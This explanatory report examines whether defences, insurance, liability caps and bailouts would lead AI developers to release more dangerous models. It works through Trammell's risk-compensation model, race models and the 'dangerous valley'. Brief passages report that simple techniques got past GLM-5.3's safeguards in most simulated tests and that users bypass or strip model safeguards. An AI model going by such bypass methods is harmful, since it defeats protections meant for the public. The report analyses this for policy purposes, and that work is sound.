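# Whether societal safety nets would lead AI developers to release more dangerous models

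## How a safety net could change a decision to release a model

A developer is a company that trains an advanced AI model and decides whether, when and how to release it. Some of the resulting harm falls on people who had no part in that decision, such as patients at a hospital that criminals hack with the model's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, because developers don't bear all the harm their products cause. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money preventing it.

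A safety net is any arrangement outside the developer that reduces the harm a release does or shifts the burden of that harm away from the developer. The worry is that a company protected in this way will take less care. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that most poorer countries lack the institutions to adapt to powerful AI by 2030, so better protection in the countries that build the models does not justify incautious releases. This warning assumes that developers might treat such protection as a justification, and whether they would is an open question.

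### What a developer decides

Developers can release a model to different degrees. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman. It starts with a model that nobody outside the company can use and passes through gradual release, hosted access and access through a programming interface. It ends with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run the model) and full openness. The developer gives up some control at each step. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can watch for misuse and cut off offenders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that publishing the weights creates permanent and widely distributed access. A developer that regrets publishing them cannot recall the copies.

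*Beyond Release* (2025) treats a release decision as a choice about whether to make part of a system available and to whom, and cautions that this leaves out how easily people can use it. A simple interface can put even a closed model within reach of malicious people with few computer skills. Developers also decide when to release a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic, a leading American developer, made all these choices for one line of models in 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, from the general public. Eleven partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received it for defensive work. In June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with classifiers, which are separate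 AI systems that detect likely misuse and pass requests about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Vetted partners got the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept this split between public and vetted access.

A safety net might lead a developer to release a model it would have held back, or to release a model months earlier, to more people, or with weaker safeguards than it otherwise would.

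### Four kinds of safety net

Defences such as vaccine stockpiles and patched software make the harm itself rarer or smaller. Anthropic reported that by late May 2026 the Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Repair was slower, and the maintainers of open-source programs had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That count was bound to rise, since most of the disclosures were recent, but finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed. A developer that relied on these defences before the patches arrived would overestimate how much they protect people.

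Insurance and compensation change who pays for harm without reducing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes several ways to cover losses from AI catastrophes. Developers could insure one another through a mutual insurer, as American nuclear plant operators do, or insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, which pass part of the risk to investors. If damages would bankrupt the firm at fault, the law could make the rest of the industry share what that firm can't pay.

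A liability cap legally limits what a firm must pay for the harm it causes, and victims bear any losses above the cap unless someone else covers them. The last kind of safety net is rescue, in which a government uses public money to keep a failing firm in business. Rescue can have an effect even if it isn't written down anywhere. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues for insuring AI catastrophes partly because governments already create moral hazard "by default".

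Defences are harm-reducing nets, while insurance, compensation, caps and rescues are loss-shifting nets. An arrangement's category depends on what it does rather than its name, and some arrangements fit both categories. For example, an insurer that inspects its customers may prevent accidents as well as pay for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when insurers make that effort. Shifting a loss does not always relieve the developer. If a public fund pays victims who could never have won a lawsuit, the cost moves from the victims to the taxpayer, and the developer faces the same risk of loss as before.

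### Adaptation, with releases held fixed

Much of the case for harm-reducing nets in AI is made using the term "adaptation". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines this as adjusting society to reduce the expected damage from AI, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". In the paper's account of how harm happens, someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation begins at the point of use, so it excludes staged release and restricted access, which act on the spread.

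Society can then avoid harmful uses of a model, defend against them or remedy their effects. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of spear phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails tailored to their targets, in this case to steal documents from an arms manufacturer. The firm can make the attack harder to mount by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails and limit who may open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents on its servers so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

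The scheme does not separate measures that reduce harm from those that shift loss. For attacks on critical infrastructure, it lists compensation alongside redundant systems such as backup power for hospitals. Backup power keeps patients alive, while compensation spreads the cost of the attack. Grouping them is reasonable in a list of useful measures, but they can change a developer's incentives to release a model in different directions.

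Adaptation is defined by holding the spread of AI fixed, much as climate adaptation takes a given amount of warming as its starting point. This doesn't mean the spread will stay fixed, and Bernardi and colleagues give a reason to think it won't. They write that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from openly released models is to restrict openness, but that with it, society has a better chance of enjoying the benefits of openness while suffering less of the harm. This is an argument for releasing more once defences are in place, and a developer could reason the same way, with or without good grounds.

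### Moral hazard, risk compensation and crowding out

Economists distinguish several ways protection can change the behaviour of the people who create a risk. People often confuse these effects, which call for different remedies.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory or adopted "no-fault" rules, which limit lawsuits against the driver who caused an accident. Compulsory insurance laws led some uninsured drivers to buy insurance, which allowed the researchers to estimate its effect on driving. They estimated that each one-percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2 percent, and that no-fault limits on liability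 raised them by about 6 percent. Within four years of a law's passage, the estimated effects are in the same direction but not statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that drivers took less care when they were liable for less of the financial loss, even though they still risked injury or death.

Risk compensation occurs when a protection reduces harm and people respond by taking more risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic. People did stand closer to someone in a mask, but this cancelled at most part of the mask's protection. Sometimes the response is too small to detect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts reduced road deaths overall and found no significant support for the theory that belted drivers compensate with riskier driving. Compared with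 the insurance results, this hints that people respond more to lower financial losses than to less severe injuries. Cohen and Dehejia noted the contrast but did not settle its cause. It would be rash to apply it to AI developers, because a seat belt protects the driver who wears it, while patched software mostly protects people other than the developer.

Crowding out means doing less for one's own safety because others now provide it. Bennett (2012), in *Does Clean Water Make You Dirty?*, studied a survey of about 3,000 households in Cebu, a Philippine city where the water authority was extending its pipes and residents had to manage their own toilets and waste. Neighbourhoods with the most piped water tended to have the worst sanitation. A household's own tap made no difference to how clean its surroundings were, but surroundings were dirtier and diarrhoea more common where more of the neighbours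 had piped water. Bennett argues that clean water only slightly weakened each family's reason to keep things clean, but that families followed their neighbours' example, which multiplied the effect. The evidence is correlational, though the pattern held when Bennett compared the same communities and households over time. Piped water also showed no such link with school attendance, which it would not be expected to affect.

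If a developer releases a risky model because an insurer will pay the victims, that is moral hazard. If it releases a more capable model because hospitals and banks have patched their systems, that is risk compensation. Crowding out occurs if the developer releases the model it had already planned but weakens its own misuse filters because the banks now have theirs. Bennett's finding about neighbours also suggests that one developer relaxing its standards could lead its rivals to relax theirs, though the Cebu data don't cover companies.

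### A release worth 2 billion dollars

An example shows why the kind of safety net matters. Suppose a developer can either release its model now or wait six months and make it safe. Releasing now earns the developer an extra 2 billion dollars but adds a 1 percent chance of 400 billion dollars in harm, an expected cost of 4 billion. Assume that the developer cares only about its own expected gains and losses, and that the 2 billion is the only benefit of releasing early. The table compares releasing now with waiting, in billions of dollars.

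| Situation | Harm if it occurs | Society's expected cost | Developer's expected cost | Developer's net result | Society's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays in full, no net | 400 | 4 | 4 | −2, so it waits | −2 if it released |
| Defences cut the harm | 100 | 1 | 1 | +1, so it releases | +1 |
| Cap limits the bill to 50 | 400 | 4 | 0.5 | +1.5, so it releases | −2 |

Both safety nets bring the release forward by six months. With defences in place, the developer is right to release early, because the model's expected harm is now less than its earnings, and waiting would forgo $1 billion. The table leaves out the cost of the defences, and they may also protect against other companies' models. Under the cap, the developer gains $1.5 billion while everyone else loses $3.5 billion in expectation, a net loss to society of $2 billion.

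A release brings a gain G and has a probability p of causing harm H, for which the developer would pay B. The developer releases the model when G is greater than pB, but the release benefits society only when G is greater than pH. Releases are therefore bad when G is greater than pB but less than pH. With these figures, G/p is 200 billion dollars, so capping the developer's bill at 250 billion would not change its decision, and neither would defences that cut the harm only to 250 billion.

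Insurance could lead the developer to release or to wait, depending on the premium. If an insurer knew the odds and charged 4 billion to cover the entire loss, the developer would still wait. At a flat premium of half a billion, the developer would release, as it does under the cap, but the insurer would bear the difference rather than the victims.

The same figures apply to the developer's own precautions. A filter might cost 200 million dollars and lower the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If the disaster would do 400 billion dollars of harm, the filter saves an expected 400 million and is worth buying. If defences have cut the harm to 100 billion, it saves only 100 million, and society is no worse off when the developer drops it. Under the cap, with the harm still at 400 billion, the filter saves society 400 million but the developer only 50 million, so the developer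 drops it even though society needs it.

A safety net becomes a problem when it lowers the developer's expected cost by more than it lowers society's. The defences lowered both by 3 billion, while the cap lowered the developer's cost by 3.5 billion and left society's unchanged. More releases, or even weaker safeguards, are therefore not in themselves a sign that a net has failed.

That rule assumes a developer that would otherwise pay for all the harm it does, but some firms could not pay even if a court ordered them to. If a developer expects to pay for only 60 percent of the harm, a 1 percent chance of $400 billion in harm gives it an expected bill of $2.4 billion. This exceeds the $2 billion gain from release, so it waits. If defences cut the potential harm to $300 billion, its expected bill falls to $1.8 billion and it releases the model. The expected cost to society is then $3 billion,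 which leaves society $1 billion worse off than if the developer had kept waiting, even though the defences reduced the harm. How much harm a harm-reducing safety net causes or prevents therefore depends partly on how much developers stand to lose before it is in place.

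## The view that safety nets would make releases more dangerous

Some researchers worry that protecting society from AI would encourage developers to release models they would otherwise hold back, and that this could leave the public less safe than before. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers hold back partly because they fear the harm a release could do.
2. Protection from outside the developer reduces that fear.
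3. Developers notice the protection and respond by taking more risk or less care.
4. Their response uses up the gain in safety, or more than uses it up.

Many people would accept that developers take more risks when safety nets are in place, but expect this to undo only part of the benefit, as happened with face masks. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell built a model in which the added risk outweighs the benefit, even though the developer is rational and understands the risk perfectly.

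### A model in which safety work backfires

In Trammell's model, an AI system either causes an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its prospects) as soon as the developer deploys it, or turns out to be safe. Three quantities matter:

- S is the amount of safety work that people outside the developer have done.
- C is how capable the system is, or how widely the developer deploys it.
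- k is how much better the developer considers a world without advanced AI than a catastrophe.

The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Survival is certain when C is zero and becomes less likely as C grows. For any given C, it becomes more likely as S grows. The developer's payoff is C + k if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't, so the expected payoff is (C + k) × exp(−C/S).

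Each extra unit of capability raises the payoff from survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer adds capability until these are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it deploys nothing. At C = S − k, the probability of survival is exp(k/S − 1), which falls as S rises whenever k is positive.

The table shows the result when k is 1. In the two right-hand columns, the developer can't usefully raise C above 3.

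| Outside safety work (S) | C with no upper limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer could double C and face the same risk as before. Instead it triples C, from 1 to 3. Trammell compares safety work to a technology that makes carrots cheaper to grow, which can lead a shopper to buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work means that extra capability adds less risk, so the developer chooses more capability and a lower chance of survival.

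The result depends on k. If the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 no matter how much safety work others do. If it thinks such a world is even worse, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell considers a positive k more typical, and when k is positive, safety work lowers the chance of survival.

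The developer gains from this by its own standards. With no limit on C, its expected payoff rises from 1 when S is 1 to 1.21 when S is 2 and 1.89 when S is 4. Someone who shared its values would welcome the extra safety work even though it makes a catastrophe more likely. But the public may value the existing world more than the developer does. If the public agrees with the developer about the benefits of AI but sets k at 5, its expected payoff drops from 5 to 3.6 when S rises from 1 to 2, and is still only 3.8 when S is 4.

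Trammell has in mind work that makes AI systems themselves safer, but the model also covers harm-reducing nets if they raise the chance of survival at every level of capability. Loss-shifting nets, such as bailouts and liability caps, leave S unchanged but make a disaster less painful for the developer, which amounts to lowering the developer's k. With S at 2, cutting k from 1 to 0.5 raises C from 1 to 1.5 and lowers survival from 0.61 to 0.47. This applies only to smaller disasters, since an existential catastrophe would leave no one to rescue. The same formula can be used for smaller disasters if "survival" means avoiding the disaster.

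### When the response is weaker

The most extreme results hold only if a developer can always gain by adding capability. In practice, beyond some level, more capability isn't worth adding even if it is perfectly safe. Once the developer reaches that limit, it no longer responds to further safety work by adding capability, so the risk falls. With the limit at 3, survival falls from 1 to 0.47 and then rises to 0.69 when S is 8.

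Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost no one would fly and there would be very few crashes. Making planes safe enough to use therefore led to more accidents. Further improvements made each flight much safer, and since passengers have little to gain from reckless flying, pilots didn't offset the gains in safety by taking more risks. Heroin, by contrast, may still be on the downward side of the U. It kills fewer people than alcohol, but Trammell suspects that if it were only as dangerous as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and more would die.

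So the argument is strongest when fear of harm keeps a developer far below the capability it would otherwise choose. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that this described AI developers, saying that people weren't showing "meaningful restraint" and might never show it. If companies are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up, so its benefits remain. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought restraint could well become more common once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Anthropic showed restraint when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, but two months later it released a filtered successor to everyone. This suggests that fear of harm was by then limiting what the public could do with such a model more than whether they could have one.

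The effect also depends on when the developer responds. Suppose the developer has chosen C = 1 because S is 2, and only then do outsiders raise S to 4. If the developer can't change its plans, survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. If it can, it moves to C = 3 and survival falls to 0.47. Real developers can change their plans, but they take time to notice and respond, and everyone is safer in the meantime. This delay also makes compensation hard to measure, since a safety measure can appear to succeed for years before developers respond to it. But a developer that expects the protection could respond before it arrives, which would make the interim more dangerous.

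A developer might also misjudge how safe it is. If it believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have, it sets C at 2S − k. With k and S both at 1, it deploys a system with a 37 percent chance of survival, whereas it would have deployed nothing if it had known the truth. Further safety work still backfires, as it did without the mistake. The response is larger if the developer overestimates the effect of *additional* work, and smaller if it underestimates that effect. For example, a developer that thinks doubling S makes it four times as safe would choose C = 15 when S is 4, leaving a 2 percent chance of survival. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, safety measures whose effectiveness people underestimate.

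He also recommends measures that protect more against systems developers were going to deploy anyway than against the more powerful ones they are holding back. Patching the software flaws that current models can find may be one such measure, since a stronger model could find others. A defence that worked equally well against any future model would do more good if releases stayed the same, but it would also give developers less reason to wait.

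Trammell expects that in most cases extra risk-taking will offset only part of the benefit of a safety improvement, because the improvements that have been measured usually do some good. He takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. The model uses illustrative numbers to show that it can be rational to take on enough extra risk to outweigh the benefit.

### Developers in a race

Trammell reports that evidence of risk compensation is especially strong in stock-car racing, where driving a little faster can win the race. AI developers also compete, and there are several models of how competition affects the benefits of safety work.

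In the model behind Trager, Bova and colleagues' *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), a firm that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which helps it beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes what might follow if researchers found a cheap way to make AI systems safer and shared it with every company. Each firm could build its planned system at less risk, or a more capable system at the old level of risk. A firm that chose safety might lose to one that chose capability, so competition can erase the whole safety benefit.

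The exception is a firm already at its "performance boundary", where further capability gains are too expensive to pursue. For such a firm, safety improvements always reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation reaches the odd conclusion that safety work may help most when companies don't care about safety, because those companies have already pushed capability to the boundary. Among somewhat cautious companies, small safety improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest improvements are sure to help.

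These researchers disagree with Trammell about how often safety work would raise total risk. In their model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. They call this an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice. Trammell thinks it should be typical when k is positive and the developer is far from its limit. Both results depend on assumptions that no one has tested on AI companies. It is safer to rely on the conclusion they share, that developers respond less as they approach the most capability they could want.

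Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology works without disaster if that state wins. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. A disaster hurts both states equally. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster lowers a state's payoff by an amount called enmity, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0.

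If both states know each other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 produces a safety level of 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.09, safety drops to 0.1, and the winner has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster. Close races are dangerous in this case because the leader cuts safety to avoid being overtaken. When luck matters more to who wins, cutting safety gives a state less advantage, and both states are usually more careful.

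Emery-Xu and colleagues did not include a safety net in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose it cuts everyone's loss from a disaster by a fifth, and both states would still rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. In their equations, the leader's safety then also falls by a fifth, because disaster is now less bad relative to losing. The effect on expected harm depends on how careful the leader was. If its safety was 0.8, it falls to 0.64, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 36 percent. Expected harm rises by 44 percent, even though each disaster does a fifth less harm. If the leader's safety was only 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 80 to 84 percent, and expected harm falls by 16 percent. As in Modeling Cooperation's account, protection helps most when competitors are least careful.

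Crowding out also occurs in this model. When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state has less control over the total risk and so less reason to sacrifice performance for safety. With enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its own capability, each state's safety is 45 percent lower when the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's than when only the winner's choices matter.

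Rivalry does not always make competitors reckless. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably improve safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

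*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safety net that lowered the shared risk could therefore start a race that fear of disaster had prevented. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which had people choose between safe and unsafe development, found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a developer's position in the race could affect its decisions more than society's protections do.

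### The dangerous valley

Even without a race, a developer may take risks that society would reject, because other people bear much of the harm. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call one result of this the "dangerous valley". Improving an AI system's alignment, which they define as how far the system acts as its developer intended, may make it safe enough that the developer wants to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society.

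The example of the release worth 2 billion dollars contains such a valley. The developer that expected to pay for only 60 percent of the harm releases the model once defences cut the potential harm below about 333 billion, but the release benefits society only once the harm falls below 200 billion. A potential harm of 300 billion is inside the valley, so society benefits only if defences reduce the harm further, for example to 150 billion.

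A developer that would pay for all the harm it caused faces no valley, because it and society would want the release at the same point. Trammell's result does not depend on the developer escaping part of the harm, since his developer can make a catastrophe more likely while suffering as much from it as anyone else. The two arguments therefore call for different remedies. Making developers pay for more of the harm narrows the valley, but it would not stop a developer that paid for all of it from accepting more risk in return for a more capable system.

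Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator could block deployments that pose more risk than society will accept, and limits on how many organisations can deploy dangerous systems on their own. They also warn that alignment work could give people a false sense of security, leading them to overestimate a system's safety and skip other precautions. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect that these problems can be managed. They also recommend "hardening" society against misuse, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities. They see the valley as a reason to regulate deployment while building defences.

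### Problems that decision-makers can't see

The developer in Trammell's argument knows which dangers exist. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that safety work can backfire because real decision-makers don't have this knowledge. Some problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment until they seem solved. Others are "illegible" because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without solving them. Solving the legible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. On this reasoning, work on highly legible problems has little value or even does harm, and making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

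Dai's examples of legible problems include AI systems that help terrorists build biological weapons. If vaccine stockpiles and other defences made such attacks much less dangerous, developers would lose one of the clearest reasons to delay a release. One commenter read the argument roughly this way and said it had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

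Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster through a problem its developer can see and a 5 percent chance through one it can't. Without societal defences, the developer would wait two years for a solution to the visible problem. Researchers would also discover the hidden problem in that time, and the total risk would fall to 2 percent. Defences that cut the visible risk to 0.5 percent would lead the developer to release the model now instead, at a total risk of about 5.5 percent. But if the developer would have released the model now anyway, the same defences would cut the total risk from about 8 percent to 5.5.

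Several people who replied to Dai thought the second case was closer to reality. One called the idea that leaders would stop for a visible problem the "halt assumption", and pointed out that the US Defense Department announced a $200 million contract with the developer xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had a public scandal in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if everyone could see a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that the argument could instead refer to whichever problems do delay deployment. The argument then holds, but it counts against a defence only if someone can show that the danger the defence addresses would have delayed a release. Whether developers' written release rules provide such a link is an empirical question.

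Other commenters objected that problems become visible gradually, and that people often come to understand a problem by trying to solve it while they only half understand it. Work on defences could also reveal problems. A hospital that tries to protect itself against AI-assisted hacking may discover how exposed it is, and a failed defence can persuade policymakers to be more cautious. Dai acknowledged a related argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving visible problems in current systems may be necessary for solving less visible ones later. Dai replied by asking whether working on still less visible problems would be safer and more valuable.

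A more general objection was that it is suspicious to argue against doing good because other people may respond badly. Dai pointed out that developers of more capable AI could defend their work the same way, since a capable system also does no harm unless someone deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. The commenter saw a difference of degree, because building a dangerous system contributes to the harm more directly than protecting people from it does. This seems right, but it leaves open how large the bad response would be.

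### The climber and the net

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give an argument that would apply even if developers never became less cautious. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will get her higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a minor injury into a fatal one. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail and safety measures only postpone the failure, the system will be more powerful when it fails and can do more damage.

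Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, an argument that seems sound but leads to a conclusion most people find implausible. An optimist could deny that a serious failure is certain. Someone else could accept that it is certain but put a safety net under the climber, so that falling from higher up no longer does more harm. They call this second reply "mitigation", and it is essentially the case for harm-reducing nets. They think that it and the other replies they consider face serious challenges. Safety mechanisms depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction.

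The worry is that developers who know defences are in place may release more dangerous models, much as people may build houses behind a new levee. The defences would then have to work against those models, which may be much more dangerous than the ones that prompted the defences. For example, a hospital that has patched every flaw Mythos Preview could find is safer from that model, but if those patches encourage a developer to release a stronger one, the hospital's safety depends on how well it withstands the stronger model.

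## The view that defences are needed whatever developers do

Some researchers think the hospital should patch its systems anyway, because they expect attackers to get a stronger model whatever its developer decides. They want society to build defences now, and they give much less attention to how developers might respond.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any moment, and policies that target a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, which keep getting more expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once someone has reached it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which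 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Preventing misuse means restricting a fixed level of capability. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Keeping an AI capability from terrorists indefinitely would become similarly invasive and less and less effective.

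Toner therefore proposes using what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes available to everyone. During the buffer, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by training power grid operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private and delaying open equivalents. Better forecasts also allow preparation to start sooner. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that researchers in early 2025 expected scores on a software engineering test to rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026, and that the leading models reached around 80 percent. However, a test score is easier to predict than the date when a model will help a novice attack a power grid.

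At hacking, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed models by six to ten months through most of 2025. By mid-2026 this buffer had shrunk to four to seven months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government testing centre CAISI, similarly found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February at hacking and one from the previous December overall.

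AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete software exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a measurement by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives GLM-5.3 a slightly longer lag than AISI found for its predecessor.

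### Why restricting release is not enough

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One technical advance that made models much cheaper to train could remove that control, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences. Resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, is spread across many institutions and works wherever the danger comes from. For example, DNA screening obstructs a bioterrorist whether they used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

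Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When self-spreading programs first attacked the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies defended themselves successfully by paying outsiders to report flaws, building safer browsers and improving their patching, not by restricting access to computers. Later, anyone could download free tools that found flaws at a scale no human could match, and these tools became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

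A developer's own safeguards may also fail. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloadable model and that users can write prompts that bypass those of closed models. Weights can also leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta made them available to researchers on request. Safeguards that do work also obstruct legitimate users, because a filter that blocks questions about virology stops students and medical researchers as well as terrorists.

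Capabilities can spread even when a developer withholds its newest model, because people can do more with existing ones. The policy organisation Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos's findings with older, commercially available Claude models and a "harness", software that organises the models' work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds the case of people who combine existing models with sensitive biological data.

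### A reply to the moral-hazard worry

Neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan discuss whether defences would make developers less careful, but their claims suggest an answer. A dangerous capability will reach the public within months even if the company that first develops it holds it back. Competition determines when models are released, and fear of harm has little influence. Leaving society undefended would therefore do very little to make developers more careful, and it would expose people to all the models that are released anyway.

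If a dangerous capability will become public anyway, defences can reduce total harm even if they encourage its developer to release it sooner. As a rough example, suppose the capability will become public in five months whatever its developer does, and will then do $1 billion of harm a month for two years, until society has fully adapted. The total is $24 billion, and defences that cut the monthly harm by a quarter reduce it to $18 billion. If the defences also encourage the developer to release the model immediately and without restrictions, the harm lasts 29 months and totals $21.75 billion, which is still less than the $24 billion without defences. With this earlier release, the defences increase total harm only if they cut the monthly harm by less than about 17 percent (5/29).

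This developer can bring the harm forward by five months at most, so its response is limited, unlike that of Trammell's developer with no upper limit on capability. But if the defences only start working after those five months, the total rises to $23 billion and most of the benefit is gone. The calculation also assumes that an early release doesn't speed up later ones, and that harm accumulates steadily rather than arriving in one catastrophe.

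### Whether the capability arrives anyway

A few firms still control the first release at the frontier, and that release can affect how quickly others catch up. Competitors who can use a frontier model may be able to copy its abilities sooner through distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of a more capable one. If so, an early release could bring forward later capabilities as well as the released model's own, and one developer's haste could cause more than five months of harm.

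The claim can also be true of each company without being true of the industry as a whole. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues discuss judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies, and warn that small additions from successive releases can compound into a large increase. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk because its rivals have something similar, even as their releases together make the world much more dangerous.

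It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond hacking. AISI tested only hacking, and says its results cannot be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

### Whether fear of harm affects releases

Safety concerns, as well as competition, affect when developers release models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested its controls and gave selected security partners access. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for longer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

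These cases suggest that fear of harm delays releases by weeks or months and also affects who gets access and with what safeguards. Z.ai's delay was short and produced only weak safeguards. Still, a safety net could weaken developers' caution about access and safeguards without changing a release date.

Toner's own proposal would have a problem if good defences led developers to stop keeping their newest models private. The buffer exists partly because of this practice, which she calls valuable and wants to preserve. Without it, society would have less time to prepare for the next capability.

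### What a few months can buy

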